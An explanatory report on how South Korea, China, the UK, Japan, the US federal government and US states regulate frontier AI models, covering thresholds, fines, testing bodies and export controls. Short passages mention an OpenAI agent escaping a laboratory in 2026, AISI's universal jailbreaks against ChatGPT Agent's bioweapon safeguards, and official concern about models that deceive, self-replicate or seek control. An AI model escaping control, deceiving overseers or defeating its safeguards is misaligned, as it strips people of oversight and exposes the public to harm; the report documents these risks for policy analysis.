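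The complaint about the final report is persuasive. A company may need more than 15 days to find out what caused an incident, and the EU's code allows 60 days after resolving it. The case against the 24-hour report is weaker, since a first warning can be short and the ministry may need it while the harm is still spreading. But the deadline is stricter than the EU's or California's. The EU's code allows between two and 15 days for a first report, and California requires one within 24 hours only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

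Another dispute concerns companies that modify someone else's model. Under the draft, a company that brings a model within Article 32 through a "substantial modification" takes on all the duties, and fine-tuning counts towards cumulative compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and a customer adds 10^25 FLOP of further training. The total reaches 10^26, so the customer could become responsible for risks from the original training, even though it may never have seen the training data. The original developer would have no duties under Article 32. In the EU, the customer would not become a provider, because it added only a ninth of the original compute and the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third. BSA proposes making the customer responsible only for risks created by its own changes.

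### Foreign developers

Article 36 requires foreign AI companies above a size set in the decree to appoint a domestic representative if they have no address or place of business in South Korea. The representative deals with the government on the company's behalf, because a Korean ministry would struggle to supervise a company with no presence in the country. The EU has a similar rule for most non-EU providers.

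The duty to appoint a representative is administrative, but it matters in South Korea because the leading frontier developers are American and Chinese. It is also easier to enforce than the safety duties. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the ministry can fine a company directly for failing to appoint a representative, but it must order a company that neglects its risk assessment to correct the problem before fining it. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to check their compliance before launching a product there.

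### Fines and the grace period

The Act allows the minister to investigate after learning of a possible breach of Article 32 or receiving a complaint about one. The minister can then order the company to stop or correct the violation. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,300), which is also the maximum for failing to appoint a representative. Jie reports that the law does not impose criminal penalties.

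The maximum fine is trivial for a frontier developer. Even at one dollar per chip-hour, training a model with 10^26 FLOP on the example cluster would cost about $70 million, more than 3,000 times the maximum fine. EU fines can reach hundreds of millions of euros, but neighbouring Japan's AI Promotion Act is more lenient than South Korea's law and has no fines for developers.

The ministry also announced a grace period of at least one year, until January 22, 2027 or later, during which it planned not to investigate or sanction companies. Officials said they might extend it depending on international standards and market conditions. The ministry set up a support desk to advise companies on whether the law covers them. In August 2026, when the EU's AI Office was sending its first formal requests for information, the Korean ministry was still mostly giving advice.

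### Are the frontier duties symbolic?

Critics argued that the law was too weak before it took effect. Min made this case in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a response to the first draft of the decree in September 2025. By November, civil society groups were calling the regulation "virtually non-existent," according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI basic act spark backlash*. Their case is strong for Article 32, which covered no known model at the start. A developer that later met the conditions could ignore its duties during the grace period without risking a fine. After that, the fine for ignoring a direct order would be less than the price of a new car.

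The ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 but less than 30 billion won on safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1, according to figures obtained by the ruling-party lawmaker Lee Ju-hee (Park, 2026, *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). Computing infrastructure is expensive, so the ratio alone doesn't prove neglect. But the ministry will need specialists to judge whether a model poses a widespread risk, and the Act's duties will have little effect if nobody can check the reports.

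Business critics think the law already asks too much. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology policy institute ITIF, argues that compute is a poor predictor of risk and that Article 32 should be amended. It favors oversight based on how AI performs rather than on companies' reports about their procedures. The point about compute also supports the civil society critics, because a poor predictor of risk can miss dangerous models as well as burden harmless ones.

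The government presented the law as a starting point. The ministry wanted "minimum necessary regulation," according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*, and a period of guidance before any fines. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, told reporters in January that the Act was not perfect and had passed "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going." He also acknowledged the worries of small companies and start-ups.

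Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon gave a more general reason in September 2026, when leading American developers were calling for a slowdown. He argued that slowing down is very different for a country that is ahead than for one that must catch up and create new markets at the same time. He wanted South Korea to accelerate research and industrial use, with effective safeguards.

Bae's argument is a good reason to regulate Korean companies lightly. It is less convincing as a defence of weak frontier duties, because those duties would fall mainly on foreign developers that are already ahead. Kim's argument is better, because a government with no experience of supervising frontier models can learn from a modest law, and tightening an existing duty is easier than passing a new one. This defence depends on the government tightening the rules once powerful models arrive.

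### What the government can change by decree

Leaving the threshold to a decree makes this easier. The government revised the decree within months of its taking effect, to implement amendments to the Act that the Assembly had passed in December 2025. The ministry published its proposal on May 21, 2026, and the changes took effect on July 21, so a revision can take two months, compared with around eight for a significant US federal rule. These changes did not concern frontier models. The Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared* reports, for example, that they added agricultural workers to the groups whose access to AI the government must consider.

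The process is also public. The ministry presented its first draft of the original decree in September 2025 and later opened a revised version to 40 days of public comment. Any developer can read the threshold and calculate whether a planned training run would cross it, which is impossible with the classified threshold in US Executive Order 14409. But because the number is easy to amend, a government under pressure from industry can raise it as quickly as lower it, again without a vote in the legislature.

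In March 2026 the ministry set up a working group of academics, companies and civil society organisations to review the Act and the decree. BSA, which is taking part, expects the group to consider whether compute is still the right criterion and whether the duties should apply to models or to finished systems. BSA asked the ministry to postpone the notice until the group had finished, so that companies would not prepare for rules that might soon change. A delay would spare companies some wasted work but leave Article 32 without binding detail for longer.

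A new decree could lower the threshold or drop one of the extra conditions, but only the National Assembly can raise the maximum fine of 30 million won, because Article 43 of the Act sets it.

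## China, the United Kingdom and Japan

As of early December 2026, China, the UK and Japan appear to have no statute with duties specific to frontier models, unlike the EU and South Korea. All three governments have published documents about the dangers of advanced AI. China also requires companies to clear public chatbots with its internet regulator before launch, though mainly to control what the chatbots tell people. The UK tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, and Japan has an AI statute without fines.

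### China's filing system

China's main binding rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, an agency regulation rather than a statute. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They cover anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use.

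Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes almost every general chatbot. The Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, usually means giving the authorities information for their records. For chatbots it works as approval before release:

1. The company tests its own service against a technical standard and writes up the results.
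2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and an account through which officials can try the model.
3. If the provincial office is satisfied, it passes the file to the CAC in Beijing, which decides whether to accept it. An accepted service gets a filing number and can open to the public.

Baidu, for example, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but let in only invited users and people from a waiting list. It opened the chatbot to everyone on August 31, two weeks after the Measures took effect, once the regulator had cleared a first group of services. Several competitors opened theirs the same day. By the end of 2024, the CAC had accepted 302 services. A company that builds a product on a model that has already been accepted can usually complete a simpler local registration.

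The tests mostly concern content. In February 2024 the standards committee TC260 published a technical document for these assessments, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" and including discrimination, breaches of commercial law and infringement of personal rights. The company asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so a developer cannot pass by making the chatbot avoid every sensitive subject.

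The same document tells developers to watch for long-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for models that help with malware and biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these risks. A model could therefore pass every numerical test and still be good at finding zero-day vulnerabilities.

The Measures also allow a company to train a model and use it internally without filing, so this check would not cover an agent that escaped from a laboratory, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026. Because the Measures regulate services, it is unclear whether they apply to a developer that only publishes a model's weights for download, which is how China's leading developers release many of their models.

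Within its scope, the system has more force than the EU's rules for frontier models, which let the company decide whether to release a model. In China the regulator can prevent a launch by not accepting the company's filing. It can also order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules, and have foreign services blocked. The CAC publishes lists of the services it has accepted, but not its reasons for withholding acceptance from others.

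The national legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, which ranks above the Measures, in October 2025. The amendments took effect on January 1, 2026 and brought AI into the law for the first time. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it gives frontier developers no new duties. The amendments also raised fines for the worst breaches of network security to as much as 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

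### AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

Loss of control and weapons get far more attention in a non-binding document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 released on September 15, 2025, a year after the first version. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. They read the Framework as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk. They think it shows growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Communist Party's constant focus on content.

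The Framework describes how extremists or terrorists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Models learn the underlying science during training, and document search tools can supply what they missed. The Framework also treats open-source models as a separate risk, because flaws in a widely copied model spread to everything built on it and criminals can adapt the model for their own ends.

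Its passage on loss of control is direct for a government-backed document. It says AI could suddenly and unexpectedly become much more intelligent, acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. It recommends, among other measures, that humans make the final decisions and that systems have emergency shut-offs.

The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework was mainly a list of risks. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, describes the second as a shift to governance over the full life cycle. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European industry, notes in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the second version makes specific technical recommendations for each stage. It also includes a scheme for grading risks by where people use a system,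 how capable it is and how widely it has spread, but the grades have no legal consequences.

The Framework could be read as aimed partly at foreigners, since TC260 published it in Chinese and English, and the regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, presents it as a contribution to international cooperation. But TC260 also wrote the tests that companies must pass to file a chatbot. If the Chinese government wanted to check models for help with biological weapons before release, it could add questions to that standard and use its existing approval process.

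### Britain's promised frontier bill

The UK began with a policy white paper, published by the Conservative government in March 2023, that set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest a decision. The government asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and financial services, to apply these principles within their own fields, and created no new duties. This works adequately for a medical chatbot, which already has a regulator, but general-purpose models have none, and the companies that build products on them can do little about dangers that arise in training.

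In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised to fill this gap with "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. A few months before the election, Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, had said that a Labour government would legally require companies to share information about their testing. After Labour won, the government announced in the King's Speech of July 2024, in which the monarch reads out its legislative plans, that it intended to place requirements on these developers. It did not explain what the requirements would be in either the speech or the briefing notes.

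No frontier bill followed. The next King's Speech, on May 13, 2026, announced 37 bills, and Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* found no mention of further AI regulation among them. One bill would instead let businesses test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules. Jones (2026) also treats the omission as notable in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*.

In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of MPs mostly from the governing party, published a report on AI safety. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) states that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and identifies ten gaps. For example, the UK has no duty to report incidents, no power to halt a release, no independent check on companies' safety claims and no special safeguard for open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once released. The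 committee's proposed remedies include a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. It also wants the UK to pursue a global convention on AI safety when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

### What the AI Security Institute can and cannot compel

The UK instead has unusual expertise. It set up the AI Safety Institute around the time of the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and companies discussed frontier risks. IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* describes an institute staffed mostly by technical experts, whose mission is to keep rapid advances in AI from surprising the country. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

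AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. It also cannot order a developer to fix a flaw or delay a launch, so the developer decides when the two disagree about whether a model is safe.

At Bletchley, leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. Within months, a different committee of MPs reported that the institute had been unable to get access to some of these models. Rowe writes in *MPs on AI* that the committee called on the next government to name the developers that had refused.

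When a company does cooperate, AISI's work can change a product. Before launching ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, OpenAI gave AISI access to the system, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. AISI's testers attacked the safeguards meant to stop the agent from helping with biological weapons. They found several "universal jailbreaks," ways of phrasing requests that defeat the safeguards on many dangerous questions. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release and described the tests in its safety documentation.

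AISI was able to study parts of the safeguards that ordinary users never see, which makes it much easier to find attacks and write fixes. OpenAI had good reason to give AISI this access, since it wanted to repair the flaws before criminals found them. But the test did not stop the release, and AISI could not have stopped it. A company is less likely to keep cooperating when a test shows that its model is too dangerous to release at all, because it could lose a product.

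Cavanaugh and Camilleri nonetheless credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release and with bringing technical talent into government. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that in October 2026 AISI was evaluating the newest generation of models, after work with their developers and the US government.

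### New powers through a cybersecurity bill

The closest the UK has come to binding frontier developers is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy and for the technology companies that support them. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) page, the government introduced the bill in November 2025 and the House of Commons passed it on June 16, 2026.

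The government turned to AI only after that. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that by early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. On October 12 the government said it would consider using the bill to address loss of control over AI. It also wanted a way to learn about near misses. AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary."

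The UK government put forward its amendment on October 19. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the official purpose is to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. The details would come later in secondary legislation, which ministers write under powers granted by an act. Parliament can normally only accept or reject such legislation as a whole.

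Critics saw a much bigger change. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for the website UnHerd, Smith (2026) argues that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and punish those that refuse. The clause could reach these companies through the supply chain. For example, if an energy company uses a model, the model's developer could count as one of its critical suppliers. Smith also objects that the clause arrived at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament little time to examine it.

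The complaint about scrutiny is fair, since the Commons had finished its main debates four months earlier. MPs did consider the changes made in the House of Lords on November 24, and the Lords were due to take the bill up again on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill cannot become law until both houses agree on the text. Even if the clause survives, it would be narrower than a frontier statute. It could apply to a developer because an essential service depends on its model, so it might not cover a dangerous model that no such service used.

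### Would a British law cost access?

On December 6, business secretary Jonathan Reynolds gave the government's main argument against a frontier AI law. He said a legal duty to test models before release would be counter-productive, as reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). He fears that developers would respond by keeping their best models out of Britain. Officials also worry that a new regulator would cause AISI to lose its early access to American models.

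This argument has some merit. American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models, and Britain is a small part of their market. Britain also needs those models for its own defence. Two government pilots with frontier AI have helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in public systems. If AISI lost early access, the government might gain a legal right to information but receive less of it than it does now.

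The evidence that regulation drives models away is too weak to support the argument. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. But the UK had no frontier law, so frontier regulation can't explain its 7%. Even if the stricter EU rules caused the whole difference between the two figures, which is unlikely, they would have affected about one release in 25.

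Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had also called for testing before release to become the norm, though that would not necessarily require a law. Their side's strongest argument is that voluntary access to models is least secure when it matters most. According to Constantin, AISI found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours. If a developer stopped sharing models after a result like that, the institute could do nothing about it.

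### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the Act on the Promotion of Research, Development and Utilisation of AI-Related Technologies in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The Act is mainly meant to help Japan develop and use more AI. It set up a strategy headquarters of cabinet ministers under the prime minister and required a national plan, which the cabinet adopted in December 2025.

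The Act has no compute threshold or category for frontier models, and it does not require approval before release. Under Article 7, businesses developing or using AI "must" cooperate with government measures, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing.

Article 16, the government's main tool under the Act, directs the state to study cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and then to give companies guidance and advice. Supporters of the Act expected publicity to push companies to comply, because the government can publish its findings and name a company that behaves badly. For more serious misconduct, Japan relies on existing laws, such as those on fraud, copyright and personal data.

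An early dispute gives some idea of how this works. In October 2025, after OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 produced clips of well-known anime characters, the government asked the company not to infringe Japanese copyright. Digital minister Masaaki Taira raised the possibility of using the Act if OpenAI did not act voluntarily. OpenAI had already promised rights holders more control, so it is hard to tell how much difference the request made. The case was also easy to publicize because anyone could see the clips. If a company failed to secure its model's weights, or to test whether the model could help with weapons, outsiders would not know unless the company or a whistleblower told them.

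Japan's more specific advice on frontier risk is not in the Act. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima Process. Under the code, developers should test whether their models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, have offensive cyber abilities, or can copy themselves. Japan's guidelines for businesses incorporate these principles. Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, publishes guides to testing but is not a regulator.

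The argument for this approach is that Japan worries more about falling behind than about its own developers, and that Japanese companies tend to follow official guidance even without a penalty. This may well work for domestic businesses, but it is a poor reason to expect American or Chinese frontier developers to comply, since they have less to lose if a Japanese ministry disapproves.

### Publication and legal force

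It is tempting to judge a country's rules by how seriously its published documents treat the danger, or by whether it has passed an "AI act." Either would be misleading here:

| Instrument | Is it public? | Does it address weapons or loss of control? | Can the government enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures and filing tests | The rules are, but not the reasons for decisions | Barely | Yes, by preventing or suspending a service |
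| China's Framework 2.0 | Yes, in Chinese and English | Yes, at length | No |
| AISI's testing in the UK | Some of the results | Yes | No |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Yes | Not specifically | Only through guidance and publicity |

Publication lets developers prepare and lets outsiders criticise the government's reasoning. Framework 2.0 serves both purposes well, but Chinese developers are free to ignore it. China's filing system has strong legal force, but outsiders cannot see why the regulator held a service back. Passing a statute does not guarantee legal force either, since Japan's Act leaves frontier developers about as free as those in the United Kingdom.

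Each country therefore lacks something different. China has a working approval system and a published list of frontier dangers, and could connect them by changing a technical standard. Britain has the testers but needs an act of Parliament to let them demand access to a model. Japan would have to add penalties to its Act and build far more capacity to test models before it could enforce a safety duty.

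## The 2023 US executive order and its repeal

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), was the first American attempt to impose binding requirements on frontier AI developers. President Biden signed it on October 30, 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies on subjects from hiring to health care, but Section 4.2 used the Defense Production Act (DPA), a supply law from the Korean War, to require AI companies to provide information. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, on his first day back in office.

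### What section 4.2 required

The order applied to "dual-use foundation models," which it defined as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. These tasks included helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model with such abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

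The order also set compute thresholds, which applied until the Commerce Department chose its own. The main threshold was 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, it was 10^23 FLOP, because a specialised model far smaller than a chatbot can be useful for designing pathogens. The 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples would reach the lower threshold in about 42 minutes.

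Companies developing such models, or showing an intention to, had to keep the government informed about:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of adversarial tests, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

Anyone with a computing cluster whose theoretical maximum speed was at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power. The example cluster would just reach this threshold if its chips normally ran at 40% of their peak speed.

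The order did not require companies to get approval before training or releasing a model, set a limit on acceptable risk, or require particular tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on adversarial testing, a company had to report only the results of any tests it had chosen to run on subjects such as biological weapons and self-replication.

Section 4.2 also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. This part of the section relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main US sanctions law.

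### The survey and the proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, 88 days after the order, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified. It could act this quickly because the DPA lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," so the department did not have to write a rule first.

A single survey goes out of date as soon as a company plans another model. In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore proposed a permanent reporting duty in the Federal Register (2024). It would have worked like this:

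1. Every quarter, a company would tell BIS about any training run above 10^26 FLOP, or any large new cluster, that it had under way or planned for the next six months.
2. BIS would send questions about security, weights and test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. It would have seven days to answer requests for clarification.
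4. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this each quarter, and could stop after seven quarters in a row.

The duty to notify BIS depended only on compute, so coverage was easier to determine than under South Korea's later decree, where it also depends on how advanced and dangerous a model is. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to using compute thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

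BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year answering its questions. Divided among 15 companies, that is about two months of one employee's time each, which is trivial for a company that can afford such a training run. Companies had more reason to worry about the questions themselves, because the proposal let BIS ask about anything that raised national security concerns, and BIS acknowledged that the answers would be extremely sensitive. The DPA required BIS to keep the answers confidential, so the public would have learned little from the reports.

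### Did the order stretch the Defense Production Act?

Critics objected that Congress had written the Defense Production Act to secure supplies for national defence, and that Biden was using it to regulate the safety of a commercial technology.

The government defended its use of the DPA in the proposed rule. The DPA authorises studies of whether American industry can support national defence, which the Act defines to include homeland security. Manufacturers already put AI into aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software, and BIS expected them to need more capable models to stay competitive. The government argued that it therefore needed to know which companies could build these models, whether the models were reliable enough for work where accidents could kill people, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them.

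This is a good argument for questions about capacity, reliability and security, which any military customer would ask. It is weaker for tests of whether a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon. BIS argued that the results would show whether the defence industry needed investment to counter the danger, but that reasoning would let the government demand safety data about almost any product an enemy might misuse.

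The objection is still weaker against a reporting duty than it would be against a ban or the kind of licensing scheme that Mark and Scher rule out, because the DPA expressly lets the president demand information. Section 4.2 of the order used the DPA only for that purpose.

### NIST and the AI Safety Institute

The order also gave NIST 270 days to write guidance on secure development and adversarial testing. In July 2024 NIST published companions to its AI Risk Management Framework and to its guidelines for secure software. The AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up inside NIST shortly after the order, published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of dual-use models. The draft advised developers to anticipate dangerous abilities before building a model, protect its weights from theft, and release it only once they had the risk of misuse under control. The institute issued a revised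 draft in January 2025.

Following this guidance was voluntary, but the order linked it to the compulsory reports. Once NIST had finished its testing guidance, companies would have had to report how their models performed in any tests based on it, although no rule required them to run those tests.

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier developer. The institute also could not delay a release.

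### The repeal

Trump had campaigned on a promise to repeal the order, which his party's platform called dangerous and a hindrance to innovation. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, identifies only two main kinds of regulation in the order, on AI and cloud companies. The article describes both as small compared with the controls that Trump's own administration built in 2026.

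On January 20, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked a long list of Biden's measures. The AI order was the 59th entry, section 2(ggg), according to a statutory note reproduced by Counsel Stack. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to write an action plan for AI (Federal Register, 2025).

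The reporting rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (AGORA, 2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. BIS did not finish the rule before Biden left office, and the repeal removed the instruction behind it. But Commerce kept the underlying power because an earlier order, Executive Order 13603, which BIS had cited in the proposal, delegated the DPA's information powers to the department. The new administration could therefore have continued surveying developers.

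In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI stayed inside NIST and kept the job of testing models by agreement with their developers, focusing on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also began to evaluate foreign models, including those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Like the old institute, it had no power to demand access to a model or stop a release.

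The White House's AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, recommends more than 90 actions to federal agencies, mostly to speed up AI development, build data centres and promote American technology abroad. It created no duties for frontier developers, but it gave CAISI a leading role in evaluating frontier models for national security risks and called for research into understanding and controlling AI systems. It also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from AI safety under Biden's order to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks.

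### What survived

| Part of the 2023 programme | What it depended on | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports | The DPA and the government's willingness to use it | One survey; BIS never finished the permanent rule |
| NIST's guidance | NIST's general authority to write standards | The finished documents outlasted the order |
| AI Safety Institute | Commerce's control of NIST | Commerce renamed it CAISI |
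| Testing of new models | The developers' consent | Continued under CAISI |
| The 10^26 FLOP threshold | The order | California and South Korea later used the same number |

The order's voluntary parts outlasted its compulsory one. Finished guidance remained useful without further government action, and companies could keep sharing their models without the order and had reason to do so. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which the company fixed within one business day.

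The new administration also had a use for a testing body because it was worried about cyberattacks and Chinese competition. The compulsory reports lacked such support because companies had little reason to submit them voluntarily, and the administration, which could have demanded them, saw the order as a burden on innovation.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Five days before leaving office, the Biden administration published a binding rule on frontier models, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule was based on the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) rather than Executive Order 14110, so the order's repeal did not affect it.

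Most of the rule concerned chips. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close partners and small orders, and capped the total computing power that most other countries could import. It also created the first US export control on the weights of frontier models, under a new category, 4E091.

The category covered closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with at least 10^26 operations. Sending these weights to any other country required a licence. BIS would normally approve applications for 18 listed partners, including Japan, the UK and South Korea, and refuse them for everywhere else. If they met security requirements, companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country could receive weights without a licence at their facilities in most of the world, but not in Macau or countries under a US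 arms embargo, such as China.

BIS gave two main reasons for controlling model weights. Someone who has the weights can more easily remove a model's safeguards, and a thief can copy them around the world almost instantly. The rule therefore also applied to foreign developers that trained models covered by the rule on chips made with American technology.

It left a good deal alone:

- Foreign customers could still use any model through an app or a programming interface, because the weights stay on the developer's computers.
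- AI companies from the United States and the partner countries did not need a licence to give their foreign employees access to the weights.
- Open-weight models were exempt, as were closed models less powerful than the best open one.

The exemption for open models allowed a developer to avoid the control by publishing a model's weights, which also made them available to the people the rule was meant to stop. BIS accepted this because it knew of no open model above the threshold and thought the benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. It promised to keep watching those risks.

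The rule could have made frontier models harder to steal, but it did not require developers to test them for dangerous abilities or to keep dangerous models off the market.

### Withdrawal by press release

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, Commerce announced it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it, calling Biden's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive." One version of the press release said Commerce had "announced" a rescission, and another said it had "initiated" one.

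An agency cannot repeal a regulation by press release. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, GAO, 2026). Commerce had told the GAO that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department completed a formal repeal.

The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, since the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA. A company that relied on the press release had a reasonable defence, but a later administration might not accept it.

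The administration had difficulty replacing the rule. BIS sent the White House a final rule to implement the AI Action Plan in February 2026 and withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. This requirement was much like the one the administration had refused to enforce. The law firm Miller & Chevalier found that the bureau planned to formally repeal the earlier rule in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026.

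In June 2026, Commerce restricted two Anthropic models by private letter, while the published control on model weights was still unenforced. Just Security calls this a "remarkable contrast" with the administration's earlier hands-off approach to exports of American models. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog says the letter probably did not rely on the category for model weights.

A new chip rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it restored earlier licence requirements for many countries and restricted data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. Gayed's investment newsletter article, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), reports that it also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after the press release. The bureau's announcement,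 *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions neither the repeal nor model weights. If the repeal covered the whole Diffusion Rule, it also ended the only published US export control written specifically for the weights of frontier models.

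## The California and New York statutes and the federal effort to override them

After President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, state legislatures wrote the binding American safety rules for frontier developers. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and its statute takes effect the same day as New York's. As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force.

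### Why states moved first

According to Brookings, the federal debate stalled over innovation, competitiveness and the reach of government, which left room for California to begin with transparency rules and gather evidence for later regulation. California also had unusual leverage because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. Capitol News Illinois reports that lawmakers estimate California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and few developers could give up that many customers.

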